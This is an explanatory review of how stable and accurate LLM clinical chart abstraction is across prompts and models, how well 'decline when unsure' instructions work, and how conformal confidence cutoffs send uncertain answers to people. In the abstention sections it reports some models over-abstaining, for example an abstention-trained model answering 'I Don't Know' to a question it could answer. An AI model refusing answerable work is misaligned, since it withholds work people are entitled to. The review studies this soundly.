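The paper's explanation of the first three rows contradicts its own numbers. It says that merging raised the smaller model's agreement sharply and the larger model's only modestly, because the larger model rarely confused No with Not Documented. For acute kidney injury, though, the larger model's kappa was 0.40 below the smaller model's before the merge and 0.06 above it afterwards, so it must have risen by about 0.46 more. The overall median also rose more for the larger model (0.23) than for the smaller one (0.12).

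An earlier passage in the paper fits the numbers better, describing the larger model as more consistent about whether a finding is present but slightly less consistent about whether the note rules it out or omits it. Cognitive impairment and goals of care are exceptions because the larger model's lead on both shrank after the merge.

The mistake matters for choosing a model. Murin later ran prompt A on the remaining admissions with the smaller model, partly because of cost, and argues that the two models are about equally stable. That is true for users who need all three answers, but those who only need to know which patients have a finding would merge the answers, and the larger model is then more consistent, at 0.91 against 0.81. The paper treats the larger model's advantage as less important because users can merge the answers, but on the typical flag the advantage appears only after merging.

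For a field with this problem, changing the schema is likely to help more than refining the prompt. Murin suggests merging the two answers where the use allows it, or adding a separate field for whether the note addresses the topic. Neither change would fix every flag. Even on the larger model with merged answers, agreement was lowest for orders not to resuscitate or intubate, diagnoses still unresolved at discharge, complications acquired in hospital, and fall risk. These would be sensible fields for a person to check first.

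### Changing the model

For the main reason for admission, the model must choose one of 47 categories, so there is no split between No and Not Documented. The effects of the prompt and the model are easy to compare here because each is measured as the share of summaries whose answer changed.

| What changed | Share of summaries with a different main reason |
|---|---|
| Prompt, on GPT-5.4 | 11% to 12% |
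| Prompt, on GPT-5.4 nano | 26% to 32% |
| Model size, with the same prompt | 46% to 48% |

On the larger model, a new prompt changed about one answer in eight, while switching between the two models changed nearly half of answers. Much of the difference between models seems to involve vague categories. The smaller model put 44% of its admission labels into "other" or into group categories such as "other cardiac", compared with 26% for the larger one. Switching to the larger model could therefore make planned surgery or fractures appear to become more common only because it classifies the same admissions more specifically.

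Prompts can also change the total number of admissions in a category. On the smaller model, prompt B labeled 5.1% of admissions as an unexplained symptom under investigation, and prompt C labeled 15.5%. A hospital that tracked this category would see its share of admissions triple after changing from B to C, with no change in its patients. The prompts agreed more on conditions with clear diagnostic criteria, such as a clot in the lung.

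The flags also varied more between models than between prompts. Median kappa was between 0.32 and 0.43 when both models had the same prompt, well below the 0.68 or 0.69 between prompts on one model. Merging No and Not Documented raised the kappa between models to about 0.7, so much of their disagreement was again between those two answers.

This result does not show that the model generally matters more than the prompt, because it compares one fairly large change of model with a few limited changes of prompt. All three prompts contain the same 47 definitions and nearly the same advice on avoiding vague categories, and Murin had already rewritten one to agree with the others. A vendor's prompt and a hospital's would share much less wording.

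The two models, however, differ greatly in capability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* reports scores of 75.0% for GPT-5.4 and 39.0% for nano on a test of operating a computer. GPT-5.4 mini, which Murin didn't test, scored 72.1%. These scores come from runs with heavy reasoning, whereas Murin switched reasoning off, and the gap between mini and the full model is much wider on some other tests. Still, a hospital that replaced GPT-5.4 with mini might see far fewer changed answers than one that replaced it with nano.

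The prompt effect also depends on the model and was more than twice as large on nano, the smaller of the two. This agrees with *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms*, which tried several prompting strategies on 12 open models and found the most noticeable effects in the smallest ones. On nano, changing the prompt altered more than half as many main reasons as changing the model did, compared with about a quarter as many on the larger model.

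The relative influence of prompt and model can also depend on the kind of answer. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measured both the originality and the number of ideas produced by the same models and prompts. Prompts accounted for 36% of the variation in originality, and the choice of model for 41%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% and 51%. These creative tasks are very different from chart abstraction.

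Murin rules out random variation between runs because the temperature was 0. However, cloud services can return different answers to the same prompt even at that setting, and the paper reports no repeat runs of an unchanged prompt. Random variation is unlikely to explain a change in nearly half the answers, but it could explain part of the change in one in eight.

In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, a study with human labels, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) asked 46 models whether each of 380 notes, including 200 MIMIC discharge summaries, documented each of 29 conditions. Every model received the same prompt structure. F1 ranged from 1.5% for the worst model to 72.5% for the best, but the top twelve were all within about 2 points of each other. The effect of the model on F1 could therefore look very large or negligible, depending on which two models a researcher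 compared.

Even the top models differed in how often they answered Yes. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B had similar F1 scores (70.3% and 71.2%), but GPT-4 found 61% of the documented conditions, while Llama found 79% and produced more false positives. The published figures imply that GPT-4 answered Yes about 1,220 times and Llama about 2,010 times. A hospital that replaced one with the other would therefore change at least 7% of the 11,020 entries, although the F1 score would change by less than one percentage point.

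A newer model can also be less accurate. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro did worse on the lung disease notes at Stanford than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Murin advises keeping the model version fixed where possible and repeating the tests when it changes, as Stanford does with its automations. Given these results, that advice holds whether or not the model matters more than the prompt.

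### Testing without human labels

A small number of notes is enough to give a useful estimate of agreement between prompts. On the smaller model, median kappa was 0.70 on 150 summaries and 0.65 on 5,000. A hospital could therefore use a few hundred unlabeled charts to find which of its common fields are least stable. Rare findings need more charts, because a kappa based on two or three Yes answers is unreliable.

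Disagreement also sets a minimum error rate. If each summary has exactly one right main reason, two prompts that disagree on 12% of summaries must have an average error rate of at least 6%. By the same reasoning, the two GPT-5.4 models must be wrong about the main reason at least 23% of the time on average, though the smaller one could be making nearly all of the errors. The minimum would be lower if some admissions have two equally defensible main reasons, such as sepsis and heart failure.

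Agreement between prompts doesn't limit how many answers are wrong, because every prompt can lead to the same wrong answer. Murin's field for functional status (how much help a patient needs with daily activities) shows how this could happen. The three prompts agreed on more than 96% of summaries, the highest agreement among the single-choice fields. The paper describes the field as functional status at discharge, but prompts A and C ask for the patient's baseline status, and prompt A specifies that this can mean before admission. The two definitions would give different right answers for someone who walked unaided before a stroke and went home with a walker. High agreement doesn't show which definition the model used, and a researcher who relied on the column's name could misread the data.

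Comparing models with a clinician can reveal errors that the models share. In *CareTransition-Audit* (2026), eleven models answered 46 questions about the completeness of each of 50 MIMIC discharge summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest kappa with the clinician, about 0.50, and matched 80% of the clinician's answers. On questions about the patient's history and examination, kappa was close to zero for all eleven models, and the paper concludes that they consistently missed gaps in the documentation. If the models mostly missed the same gaps, comparing them only with each other would have made them look reliable. The labels came from a single clinician, and very skewed answers can lower kappa, so the result points to a problem but doesn't measure it precisely.

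A consensus of prompts doesn't replace human labels either. Murin combined 119 automated signals into a consensus and chose prompt A for the full set of admissions because it matched that consensus best. But 96 of the signals came from the three prompts' own answers, so prompt A could have been selected because its answers were the most typical of the three rather than the most accurate. The scoring also treated Not Documented as an abstention, so it gave little information about the distinction that caused most of the disagreement.

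The other 23 signals were billing codes and searches for set phrases, which are more independent of the prompts. For acute kidney injury, the model's answers agreed fairly well with the billing codes (kappa 0.77 to 0.78). For heart failure, only 29% of the admissions that the model labeled had a matching code. The other 71% could still be correct, because Murin's check used only the first-listed diagnosis, while the model was prompted for every reason that the admission addressed. Billing codes also omit conditions, so a hospital can use them to choose which charts to review, but not to decide which answer is right.

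To estimate accuracy, an abstractor has to read charts, including some on which all the prompts agree. If the abstractor checks 100 randomly chosen agreed answers for one flag and finds no errors, the true error rate among agreed answers for that flag is probably below 3%. But most of the 100 may be Not Documented, so the abstractor should also draw separate samples of Yes and No answers.

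## A cardiac registry model told to decline when unsure

A hospital that can't check every entry can instruct the model to answer when it is confident and decline when it is not, then send the declined cases to an abstractor. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance on clinical registry abstraction*, put this instruction in every prompt when they tested Claude models on heart registry questions. The models declined 1% of the time and were wrong 9% of the time, and they almost never declined on the questions they got wrong most often.

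### The test

The study had two phases and took place at two academic hospitals with different record systems. The pilot used 168 questions from the American College of Cardiology's registry of implanted heart-rhythm devices and the records of three patients. For each question, the model listed every document that might contain the answer and marked the ones it could use to answer. Questions about medical history and risk factors had an average of 89 candidate sources, and the model could use only 42% of them. Abstractors then used these lists to decide which documents the model should receive for each group of questions. For a hemoglobin value, for example, it would receive only laboratory results and reports.

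The validation phase used the College's CathPCI registry, with 232 questions and 25 patients. Some questions apply only to some patients, so there were 4,214 observations, each pairing one question with one patient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions and Claude Haiku 3.5 the simpler ones. Each prompt contained a general instruction to act as an abstractor, the registry's definition of the question, an output format, and the instruction to decline when not confident. Where the registry has a fixed list of answers, the model had to choose one or explicitly abstain, so it could decline without entering a misleading "No" or "Unknown".

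Two certified cardiac abstractors independently answered every question before seeing any model output, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They agreed on about 98% of answers. If they settled each disagreement by choosing one of their two answers, they matched the final answer about 99% of the time on average. The model matched the final answer exactly in 87% of observations, and in another 2% its reply contained the right value.

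The abstractors had also sorted the questions into six categories by how much ambiguity and clinical reasoning each involved. The table covers the 157 questions with at least 20 answers.

| Category | What the questions ask for | Questions | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication or event flag | Whether the patient received a drug or had a complication | 62 | 96.1% | 78–100% |
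| Binary clinical presence | Whether the patient has a condition such as diabetes | 41 | 94.9% | 68–100% |
| Administrative | A name, date of birth or similar detail to copy | 18 | 93.7% | 48–100% |
| Laboratory or physical measurement | A number such as weight or hemoglobin | 10 | 90.1% | 72–100% |
| Clinical interpretation | A judgment based on several documents | 22 | 76.6% | 12–100% |
| Event timing | The correct time of an event when documents may conflict | 4 | 62.0% | 20–88% |

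### How few errors the instruction stopped

The model declined to answer 43 times and gave about 400 wrong answers. Even if all 43 answers would have been wrong, declining prevented only about one error in ten. Of the answers the model gave, 90.5% were right. If it had answered everything, at least 89.6% would have been right, so declining improved the accuracy of the entries by less than one percentage point.

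The model declined more often on harder questions, from 0.2% of the time on medication and event flags to 4.9% on event timing, but the share it failed to get right rose much more, from about 4% to 38%. Matheson and colleagues publish accuracy, precision and recall for each question, from which the exact numbers of right, wrong and declined answers can be calculated. On the four main timing questions, shown in the table above, the model gave 62 right answers and 38 wrong ones, and never declined. The declines behind the 4.9% must have come from timing questions that applied to fewer patients, so that figure makes the model look more cautious than it was on the four main questions.

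The same calculation for other weak questions gives these counts:

| Question | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cath lab visit indication | 3 | 22 | 0 |
| Arrival date and time | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| History of myocardial infarction (heart attack) | 17 | 8 | 0 |
| Disease in more than one heart artery | 18 | 7 | 0 |
| Bypass surgery planned at discharge | 17 | 1 | 6 |
| All 18 questions with accuracy below 80% | 277 | 157 | 11 |

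If a hospital had relied on the instruction for these 18 questions, its abstractors would have reviewed 11 entries, and 157 wrong entries would have gone into the registry. The model never declined on 14 of the 18 questions.

The question about bypass surgery is the exception. The model declined six times and made only one error, which is how the instruction should work. It's unclear whether those six declines prevented errors, because the researchers didn't record what the model would have answered. A hospital could check this during testing by asking the model for a best guess each time it declines and comparing the guesses with the labels. If most of the guesses were right, the declines would mainly be creating extra work.

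The methods section defines accuracy as a share of the answers given, but the published results for each question count a decline as a failure. The bypass question therefore has an accuracy of 71%, slightly below the 72% for the question about disease in more than one artery, even though it produced one wrong registry entry and the other produced seven. A team that used this measure to choose between prompts could pick a prompt that makes the model guess more.

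### Weak fields behind good averages

The model's overall accuracy was 89.6% when every answer counted equally and 84.0% when every one of the 232 questions did. The first figure is higher because easy questions, such as the patient's sex, apply to everyone. The 157 questions with at least 20 answers averaged 91.5%, so the other 75 must have averaged about 68%, although each had fewer than 20 answers.

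A hospital could not tell from these averages that the model did badly on the cath lab visit indication, the reason for the patient's visit to the catheter laboratory. To choose the right code, the model has to combine symptoms, heart tracings, blood tests for heart damage and the clinical notes. It was right for 3 of 25 patients (12%). Getting the other 22 right would have raised overall accuracy by only half a percentage point, because that figure is calculated from 4,214 answers.

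Averages by category can also hide a weak field. The model's mean accuracy on yes/no questions about clinical conditions was 94.9%, with no errors on diabetes or hypertension, but its accuracy on history of myocardial infarction, in the same category, was 68%. Matheson and colleagues point to the difference between patient-reported and confirmed heart attacks, and to signs on an electrocardiogram that are hard to date. A researcher who used this field to compare patients with and without a previous heart attack would have put about a third of them in the wrong group.

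The categories help decide where to look first, since 12 of the 18 questions with accuracy below 80% were in clinical interpretation and event timing. But they would not have led anyone to the administrative question with 48% accuracy, which only asked for a name. Matheson and colleagues recommend reporting results by category and by question, and a hospital needs the results by question before it uses a field.

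### Twenty-five patients and one prompt design

With at most 25 patients per question, the accuracy figures for individual questions are rough. A measured accuracy of 68% could reflect a true accuracy from about 48% to 83%. The model had perfect scores on 61 questions, but even 25 right answers out of 25 can't rule out a true error rate of around 12%. The result for the cath lab indication is clearer, because the upper end of the plausible range for accuracy is only about 30%.

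The study also can't fully separate the difficulty of a question from the test setup. For three of the four timing questions, the model received the patient's entire record, while for most other questions it received a selection of documents. Longer input may have contributed to the low accuracy on timing, but it can't be the whole explanation, because one of those three questions, the procedure's start time, had an accuracy of 88%. The results are also harder to interpret because the study used two models and doesn't show which one answered each question.

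Matheson and colleagues think even the hard questions probably have a single right answer, because the abstractors agreed so often. The researchers did not record agreement by question or category, but a rough calculation supports their view. The abstractors disagreed on 2% of 4,214 observations, or about 84, while the model gave 157 wrong answers on the 18 weakest questions alone. Even if all the disagreements had been on those questions, they would account for only about half of those errors.

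Carta Healthcare conducted the study. Two of the four authors work there, the other two advise the company, and its abstractors produced the reference standard. The company may benefit from a finding that its abstractors are much more accurate than an unaided model. The result could still be right, but an independent test would be more convincing.

The study's main limitation for judging prompt stability is that it used only one prompt design. The researchers did not reword the prompts or report repeat runs, so the study provides no flip rate. Accuracy might fall with another hospital's wording, even on a question where it was 100%, and a differently worded instruction to decline might have stopped more errors.

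### Guessing, or confident mistakes?

Matheson and colleagues suggest that the model guessed because training rewards guessing. Suppose a model gets one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a decline. If its best guess has a 12% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.12 points on average and declining earns none, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs three points, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%:

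> p − 3(1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.75

The paper proposes a training method that would account for disagreement among abstractors. On questions where abstractors usually agree, the model would learn to read more carefully and reconcile its sources. Where they often disagree, it would learn to spread its confidence over the defensible answers. The study did not test this proposal or the explanation behind it.

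Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, blame a different part of training, in which people rate a model's replies and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. This may make models too likely to answer. Their experiments on 17 finished models can't confirm this either, because none compared versions of the same model trained with and without such ratings. Both causes could easily operate together.

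Another possibility is that the model followed the instruction and was confident in its wrong answers. An error on 22 of 25 patients looks more like a consistent misreading of the registry's definition than a series of uncertain guesses. A firmer instruction or a statistical confidence cutoff could help if the model is unsure but answers anyway, but neither would stop confident errors. For those, the hospital would need a clearer definition in the prompt or a person to check that field every time. The researchers did not measure confidence, so they could not determine which problem was more common.

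Changing the rewards can also make a model too cautious. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to abstain that was asked what a vaccine vial monitor indicates. The model chose "I Don't Know" on the grounds that the question was unclear. The paper presents this as a correct abstention, although its answer key lists one of the other options as right.

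### Abstention on medical exam questions

Several studies from 2026 tested abstention with multiple-choice medical questions. They usually removed the right answer and added an option to decline, so that any other choice was an error. In the registry test, by contrast, the abstractors had settled on an answer for every observation, so declining was never the best outcome. Exam questions are also a poor substitute for patient records, but they can still show whether a model abstains when it should.

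A model told to decline when unsure usually answers anyway. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) gave models an "I abstain" option and described it as critical to safety. The models rarely chose it, even when they couldn't see the question.

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) found in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* that a more strongly worded instruction helps. They gave five leading models 250 licensing-exam questions without a correct option and told them to abstain if no option was appropriate. On average, the models chose a wrong option about 70% of the time. When the prompt put more emphasis on abstaining when uncertain, the average fell to 48%, and Claude Opus 4.7's rate fell from 81% to 65%.

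With the stronger prompt, Grok 3's rate of wrong choices fell from 75% to 29%, but it also became less accurate on questions that did have a right answer. The other four models lost only about one point of accuracy on such questions. The wording of the instruction can therefore matter a great deal, and Matheson and colleagues' results don't prove that every instruction to decline would fail as badly as theirs. But even with the stronger prompt, the models chose a wrong option almost half the time.

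In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested questions with and without an abstain option, and with and without a key fact. They measured uncertainty by the number of answers in the model's conformal prediction set. Adding the option increased this number more than removing the key fact did, which they interpret as a benefit of offering the option.

Part of that increase occurred simply because the abstain option added a choice. On one set of questions, GPT-4o mini's answer set contained all five choices before the researchers added the option and all six afterwards, so it grew without the model becoming more cautious. None of the four GPT models ever chose to abstain, possibly because the prompt stated that one option was correct and asked for the model's best effort.

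Some smaller models abstained too often. With one prompt, Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 56% of complete questions and 66% of those with a key fact missing, so most of its abstentions had little to do with the missing information. Its accuracy on the complete questions fell from 46% to 25% when it had the option to abstain. In a separate check of models from the Qwen family, human annotators thought an expert would abstain on 38 of 49 questions with a missing fact. The models abstained on 5 of those 38, and on 2 others where it was unnecessary.

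The label on the option matters too. When Guo and colleagues removed the right answer from difficult clinical cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% and "I need assistance" 20%, each offered separately. They treat all three as forms of abstention, but "None of the above", like Not Documented in a registry, is a definite answer about the case, not an expression of uncertainty, and in this test it was correct. The difference between "I don't know" and "I need assistance" is better evidence about wording, although it is small for a sample of 400 questions.

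They also offered "I don't know" alongside "None of the above". Only 4 of the 17 models responded as expected, meaning they expressed uncertainty more often and chose wrong answers or "None of the above" less often. Several models, including GPT-5.2 on the clinical cases, chose wrong answers more often with the extra option. A hospital that adds an "unsure" option to its schema should therefore check whether the model's other answers change, as well as how often it chooses "unsure".

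Missing information doesn't always justify declining. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) criticizes earlier tests for assuming that it does, and notes that the remaining facts may be enough to answer the question. Registry rules can also supply the answer. CathPCI counts an unknown family history of early coronary disease as No, so a model that declined there would create unnecessary work.

Declining is most useful when a model does it mainly on cases it would probably get wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians who graded written answers abstained more often as the questions got harder, as their instructions intended. The two language models whose grades were closest to the physicians' never abstained. A model that agrees well with experts on ordinary cases may therefore still not decline the difficult ones.

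*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) shows why a hospital has to count the correct diagnoses lost when a model declines, as well as the wrong ones avoided. The study used 200 cases, made from 50 synthetic patients at four levels of available information. When Qwen 3.8 27B could either give a diagnosis or abstain, it was right 105 times, wrong 32 times and abstained 63 times. Yang and Wu then let the model ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. This avoided 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses but also lost 43 of the 105 right ones. Because new errors appeared in other cases, the overall rate of wrong diagnoses fell by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

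The researchers gave Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra the same three choices. In 137 of the 200 cases, the three models did not all choose the same action, even though they had identical information. Some of this disagreement may reflect different settings, since the researchers turned reasoning off for GPT but not for the others. If a hospital changed models but kept the same instruction to decline, the number of cases in its abstractors' queue and the mix of cases could both change substantially.

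## Confidence cutoffs that send uncertain extractions to a person

A hospital can use software to check the model's probabilities for each answer and send the less certain ones to an abstractor, instead of telling the model to decline when unsure. Shrestha and Kim tried this in March 2026 on drug labels and chest X-ray reports, using labeled cases to choose the cutoff, in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*. It worked less well on the X-ray reports, where the accepted answers fell short of the accuracy target.

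The approach is recent in work on clinical text. Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) had classifiers abstain on uncertain extractions, which, according to Yang and Wu, reduced the harm from wrong ones. *Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data* (Kim, Foty and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same Drexel University group, is closer to chart abstraction. It used records of 10,000 visits to 898 practices with three different record systems. The models were so overconfident that the cutoffs had to be close to the maximum. The 2026 study tests whether other kinds of documents cause the same problem.

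### From token probabilities to a cutoff

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a probability. Shrestha and Kim combine the probabilities of an answer's *m* tokens into one score, their geometric mean:

> confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

If a model writes a disease subtype in three tokens with probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.99, their product is 0.75 and their geometric mean, the cube root of that product, is 0.91. The product alone would make long answers look less certain just because they are long. But averaging can hide one doubtful token. Five tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.50 give a confidence of 0.88, even if the doubtful token is the "no" in "no effusion".

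The score is not the probability that the answer is right. Tang and Chen (2026) point out in *OmniMed-Jev* that the model's probabilities are for the next token rather than the decision. A model that is sure of the subtype but equally likely to write "SPMS" or "secondary progressive" gives each wording only about half the probability. A hospital therefore can't guarantee 90% accuracy by accepting every answer that scores above 0.90. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tried a simple rule of this kind with models that judged which of two chatbot replies people preferred. On one benchmark, between 18% and 25% of the accepted judgments were wrong.

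The alternative is to choose the cutoff from labeled cases, known as the calibration set. Shrestha and Kim look for the lowest cutoff at which the accepted answers meet a target error rate, α:

> cutoff = lowest *t* for which (wrong answers with confidence ≥ *t*) ÷ (all answers with confidence ≥ *t*) ≤ α

Here are ten invented answers, with a target error rate of 20%.

| Answer | Confidence | Right or wrong | Error rate if the cutoff is here |
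|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 0% |
| 3 | 0.97 | wrong | 33% |
| 4 | 0.95 | right | 25% |
| 5 | 0.93 | right | 20% |
| 6 | 0.90 | right | 17% |
| 7 | 0.84 | right | 14% |
| 8 | 0.75 | wrong | 25% |
| 9 | 0.66 | right | 22% |
| 10 | 0.52 | wrong | 30% |

The lowest cutoff that meets the target is 0.84. The software would accept seven answers, one of them wrong, and send the other three to a person, who would correct two and confirm one. It would then apply the same cutoff to new, unlabeled charts.

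A shorter version of the study, which Shrestha and Kim published in conference proceedings in July 2026, uses a cutoff rule with a different guarantee, that it keeps about 90% of the correct answers. The rule ranks the *n* labeled answers by confidence and accepts them down to rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. In the example, α is 20%, so the cutoff is rank 9 and the software accepts nine answers, two of them wrong. This limits how many good answers a person has to recheck, but not how many bad ones enter the database. The shorter version describes rejection rates of 9% to 13% as manageable, but they are close to the 10% the rule is designed to reject.

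The difference is largest for X-ray findings that the model labels as uncertain. Only 30.5% of GPT-4.1's extractions in this category were right, but the rule rejected only 13.4% of them. Even if all the rejected extractions were wrong, about 65% of the accepted ones were also wrong. To limit wrong entries, a registry needs the rule based on the error rate. The results below use that rule unless stated otherwise.

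### Drug labels and X-ray reports

GPT-4.1 extracted 110,664 facts from eight sections of 1,000 US drug labels. A second model, GPT-5-mini, graded each fact from 0 to 3, and 97.7% received a 3, the only grade counted as correct. In the other test, GPT-4.1 and Llama-4 Maverick extracted body parts and findings from 100 chest X-ray reports and labeled each finding as definitely present, definitely absent or uncertain. The researchers compared these extractions with physicians' annotations.

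GPT-4.1 was mostly underconfident on the drug labels, meaning more of its answers were right than its confidence implied. Its expected calibration error was between 0.004 and 0.055 in most sections, but in the section on use in children it was overconfident, with an error of 0.214. On the X-ray reports both models were overconfident, with errors from 0.102 to 0.525. Expected calibration error doesn't show whether a model is overconfident, which lets errors through without review, or underconfident, which gives abstractors unnecessary work, so a hospital has to check that separately.

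Shrestha and Kim attribute the reversal to differences between the documents. Drug labels use standard regulatory language, while radiologists write tersely and hedge, and a model may label a finding "definitely present" when the report says it "cannot be excluded". This is plausible, but the tests differed in other ways too. A model that is right 97.7% of the time can be overconfident by at most 2.3 percentage points on average, because confidence can't exceed 100%. The X-ray extractions also had to match physicians' annotations, which may be a stricter test than grading by another model. Whatever the cause, a hospital should not assume a cutoff chosen for one type of document will work for another.

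The next table, from the shorter version, shows the models' performance on the X-ray reports before any filtering, with five worked examples in the prompt. "Right" is the share of extractions that were correct, and "found" is the share of annotated items that the model extracted.

| Category | GPT-4.1: right | GPT-4.1: found | Llama-4 Maverick: right | Llama-4 Maverick: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
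| Body part | 83.4% | 93.3% | 86.5% | 89.3% |
| Finding definitely present | 82.7% | 76.9% | 90.5% | 72.4% |
| Finding definitely absent | 83.3% | 91.4% | 90.2% | 90.0% |
| Uncertain finding | 30.5% | 64.8% | 44.4% | 58.0% |

With a target error rate of 10%, a single cutoff for all categories rejected 59.3% of GPT-4.1's extractions and 19.6% of Llama-4 Maverick's. No cutoff met a 5% target for either model. GPT-4.1's lower accuracy explains only part of the difference in rejection rates. Outside the uncertain category, about 83% of its extractions were right, so if every error had received lower confidence than every correct extraction, rejecting about 8% of the extractions would have raised accuracy to 90%. The cutoff had to reject far more because many errors had high confidence.

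Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has an expected calibration error of zero, but no cutoff can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Before choosing a model to use with a cutoff, a hospital should therefore measure how well the model's confidence separates the two, for instance with AUROC.

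When the researchers set a separate cutoff for each category, every finding that either model had labeled uncertain went to a person. Judging from the published figures, GPT-4.1 had labeled about 187 findings as uncertain, 57 of them correctly, and Llama-4 Maverick about 115, 51 of them correctly. This was the right outcome because no cutoff could reach 90% accuracy on these findings.

A cutoff can't flag findings the model never extracts, because they have no confidence score. GPT-4.1 missed 23% of the findings definitely present, and Llama-4 Maverick missed 28%. This is less of a problem in a registry form, where the model must answer every field and even "Not Documented" has a score.

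With the drug labels, a single cutoff for all sections could meet the overall error target while letting through many errors in one section. The overall error rate was 2.3%, already below a 5% target, so one cutoff could accept every fact without review. But only 74.3% of the facts in the pediatric section were right. That section had little effect on the average because most of the extractions came from other sections, including 57% from adverse reactions alone. Meeting the target with separate cutoffs required rejecting between 41% and 100% of the facts in each of three of the eight sections, which must have included the pediatric section.

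### Why the accepted answers missed the target

At the 10% target, at least 90% of the accepted X-ray extractions should have been correct, but the figures for the two models were 87.6% and 87.0%. For every 1,000 extractions, GPT-4.1 would leave 593 for a person and add about 50 errors to the database, while Llama-4 Maverick would leave 196 and add about 100. The target limits the error rate among accepted extractions, so a model that accepts twice as many can add twice as many errors.

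A shortfall of two or three points could be chance if the test included only a few hundred accepted extractions. However, the way the researchers chose the cutoff also makes a shortfall likely. They tried many cutoffs and took the lowest one that met the target on the labeled cases, which tends to select a cutoff where errors happened to be rare in that sample. A prompt chosen for its score on 50 cases tends to do worse on new ones for the same reason.

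Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), whose work Shrestha and Kim cite, add a safety margin in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. They require an upper confidence bound on the error rate, roughly the highest rate plausible given the labeled cases, to be below the target. In the ten-answer example, one error among seven accepted answers gives an observed rate of 14%, but the 95% upper bound is about 52%.

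Their proof also assumes that errors change in only one direction as the cutoff moves, but in the example the error rate rises to 33%, falls to 14% and rises again. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removed this assumption by testing each candidate cutoff statistically and correcting for the number of tests.

*I-CALM* (2026) gives a practical recipe for this approach:

1. Fix a list of 101 possible cutoffs before looking at the labeled cases.
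2. For each cutoff, calculate an exact upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers, made stricter to allow for the 101 attempts.
3. Use the cutoff that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound within the target.
4. If no cutoff passes, send everything to a person.

With a target error rate of 10% and 95% confidence, a single cutoff chosen in advance would need at least 29 accepted answers with no errors. Allowing for 101 attempts raises this to 73, and any error raises it further. Collecting that many answers is manageable for a common field but difficult for a rare one. For example, the physicians had annotated only 88 uncertain findings in the X-ray reports.

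The version without a margin isn't necessarily far off. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, analyzed it directly and proved a weaker promise:

> accuracy of accepted answers ≥ 1 − α − 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] ÷ (n + 1)

Here *n* is the number of labeled cases, and K is the furthest the cutoff moves in the confidence ranking when one case is removed. E[K] is the average of K over possible samples. In the ten-answer example, removing the wrong answer at 0.97 would move the cutoff from 0.84 to 0.66, so the result depends heavily on one case. With many labeled cases and a confidence score that ranks errors well, the cutoff hardly moves. With 1,000 labeled images, Angelopoulos estimated a possible shortfall of 0.6 percentage points, and the measured accuracy was just under the 90% target.

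Badshah and colleagues tested a cutoff without a margin on 1,000 random divisions of each dataset, with 1,000 labeled cases for calibration each time. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average error rate was above the 10% target, from 10.1% to 12.4%. They propose a simple correction:

> wrong accepted answers − α × accepted answers ≤ −1

Their corrected method had error rates between 9.7% and 9.9%. It also used a better confidence score, so the correction may not account for all of the improvement. In the ten-answer example, the left-hand side is never lower than −0.4, so no cutoff passes and a person reviews all ten. Badshah and colleagues present the correction as a guarantee, but Angelopoulos warns that a similar correction can fail badly when errors don't consistently rise or fall as the cutoff increases.

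A guarantee that covers the worst case needs much more data. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the possible excess over the target becomes small only with a few thousand labeled cases. With 50,000 cases, it is still about 4% of the target, so the actual rate could reach 10.4% when the target is 10%.

A cutoff fitted to the observed error rate, as in Shrestha and Kim's study, is therefore a reasonable estimate but doesn't guarantee an error rate of at most 10%. Hospitals should also ask what kind of guarantee a vendor offers. Some hold only on average over many possible calibration sets, so an individual hospital could miss the target. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a stronger kind, in which the user chooses the maximum probability that an unlucky calibration set will let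 the error rate exceed the target.

### Several extractions from one report

Shrestha and Kim divided individual extractions at random into calibration and test sets, so findings from the same X-ray report could be in both. These findings are related. If the model misreads a radiologist's usual way of hedging, it may make several errors in one report.

Items with correlated errors provide less information than the same number of independent items. If each report has 20 items and the correlation between their errors is 0.1, then 1,000 items provide about as much information as 345 independent ones (1,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.1)). Margins of error that treat all 1,000 as independent are therefore too narrow.

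The random division also makes the test easier than real use, because the cutoff is tested on other findings from the same 100 reports, whereas a hospital will use it on new reports. Accuracy fell short even in this test, so the shortfall on new reports could be larger.

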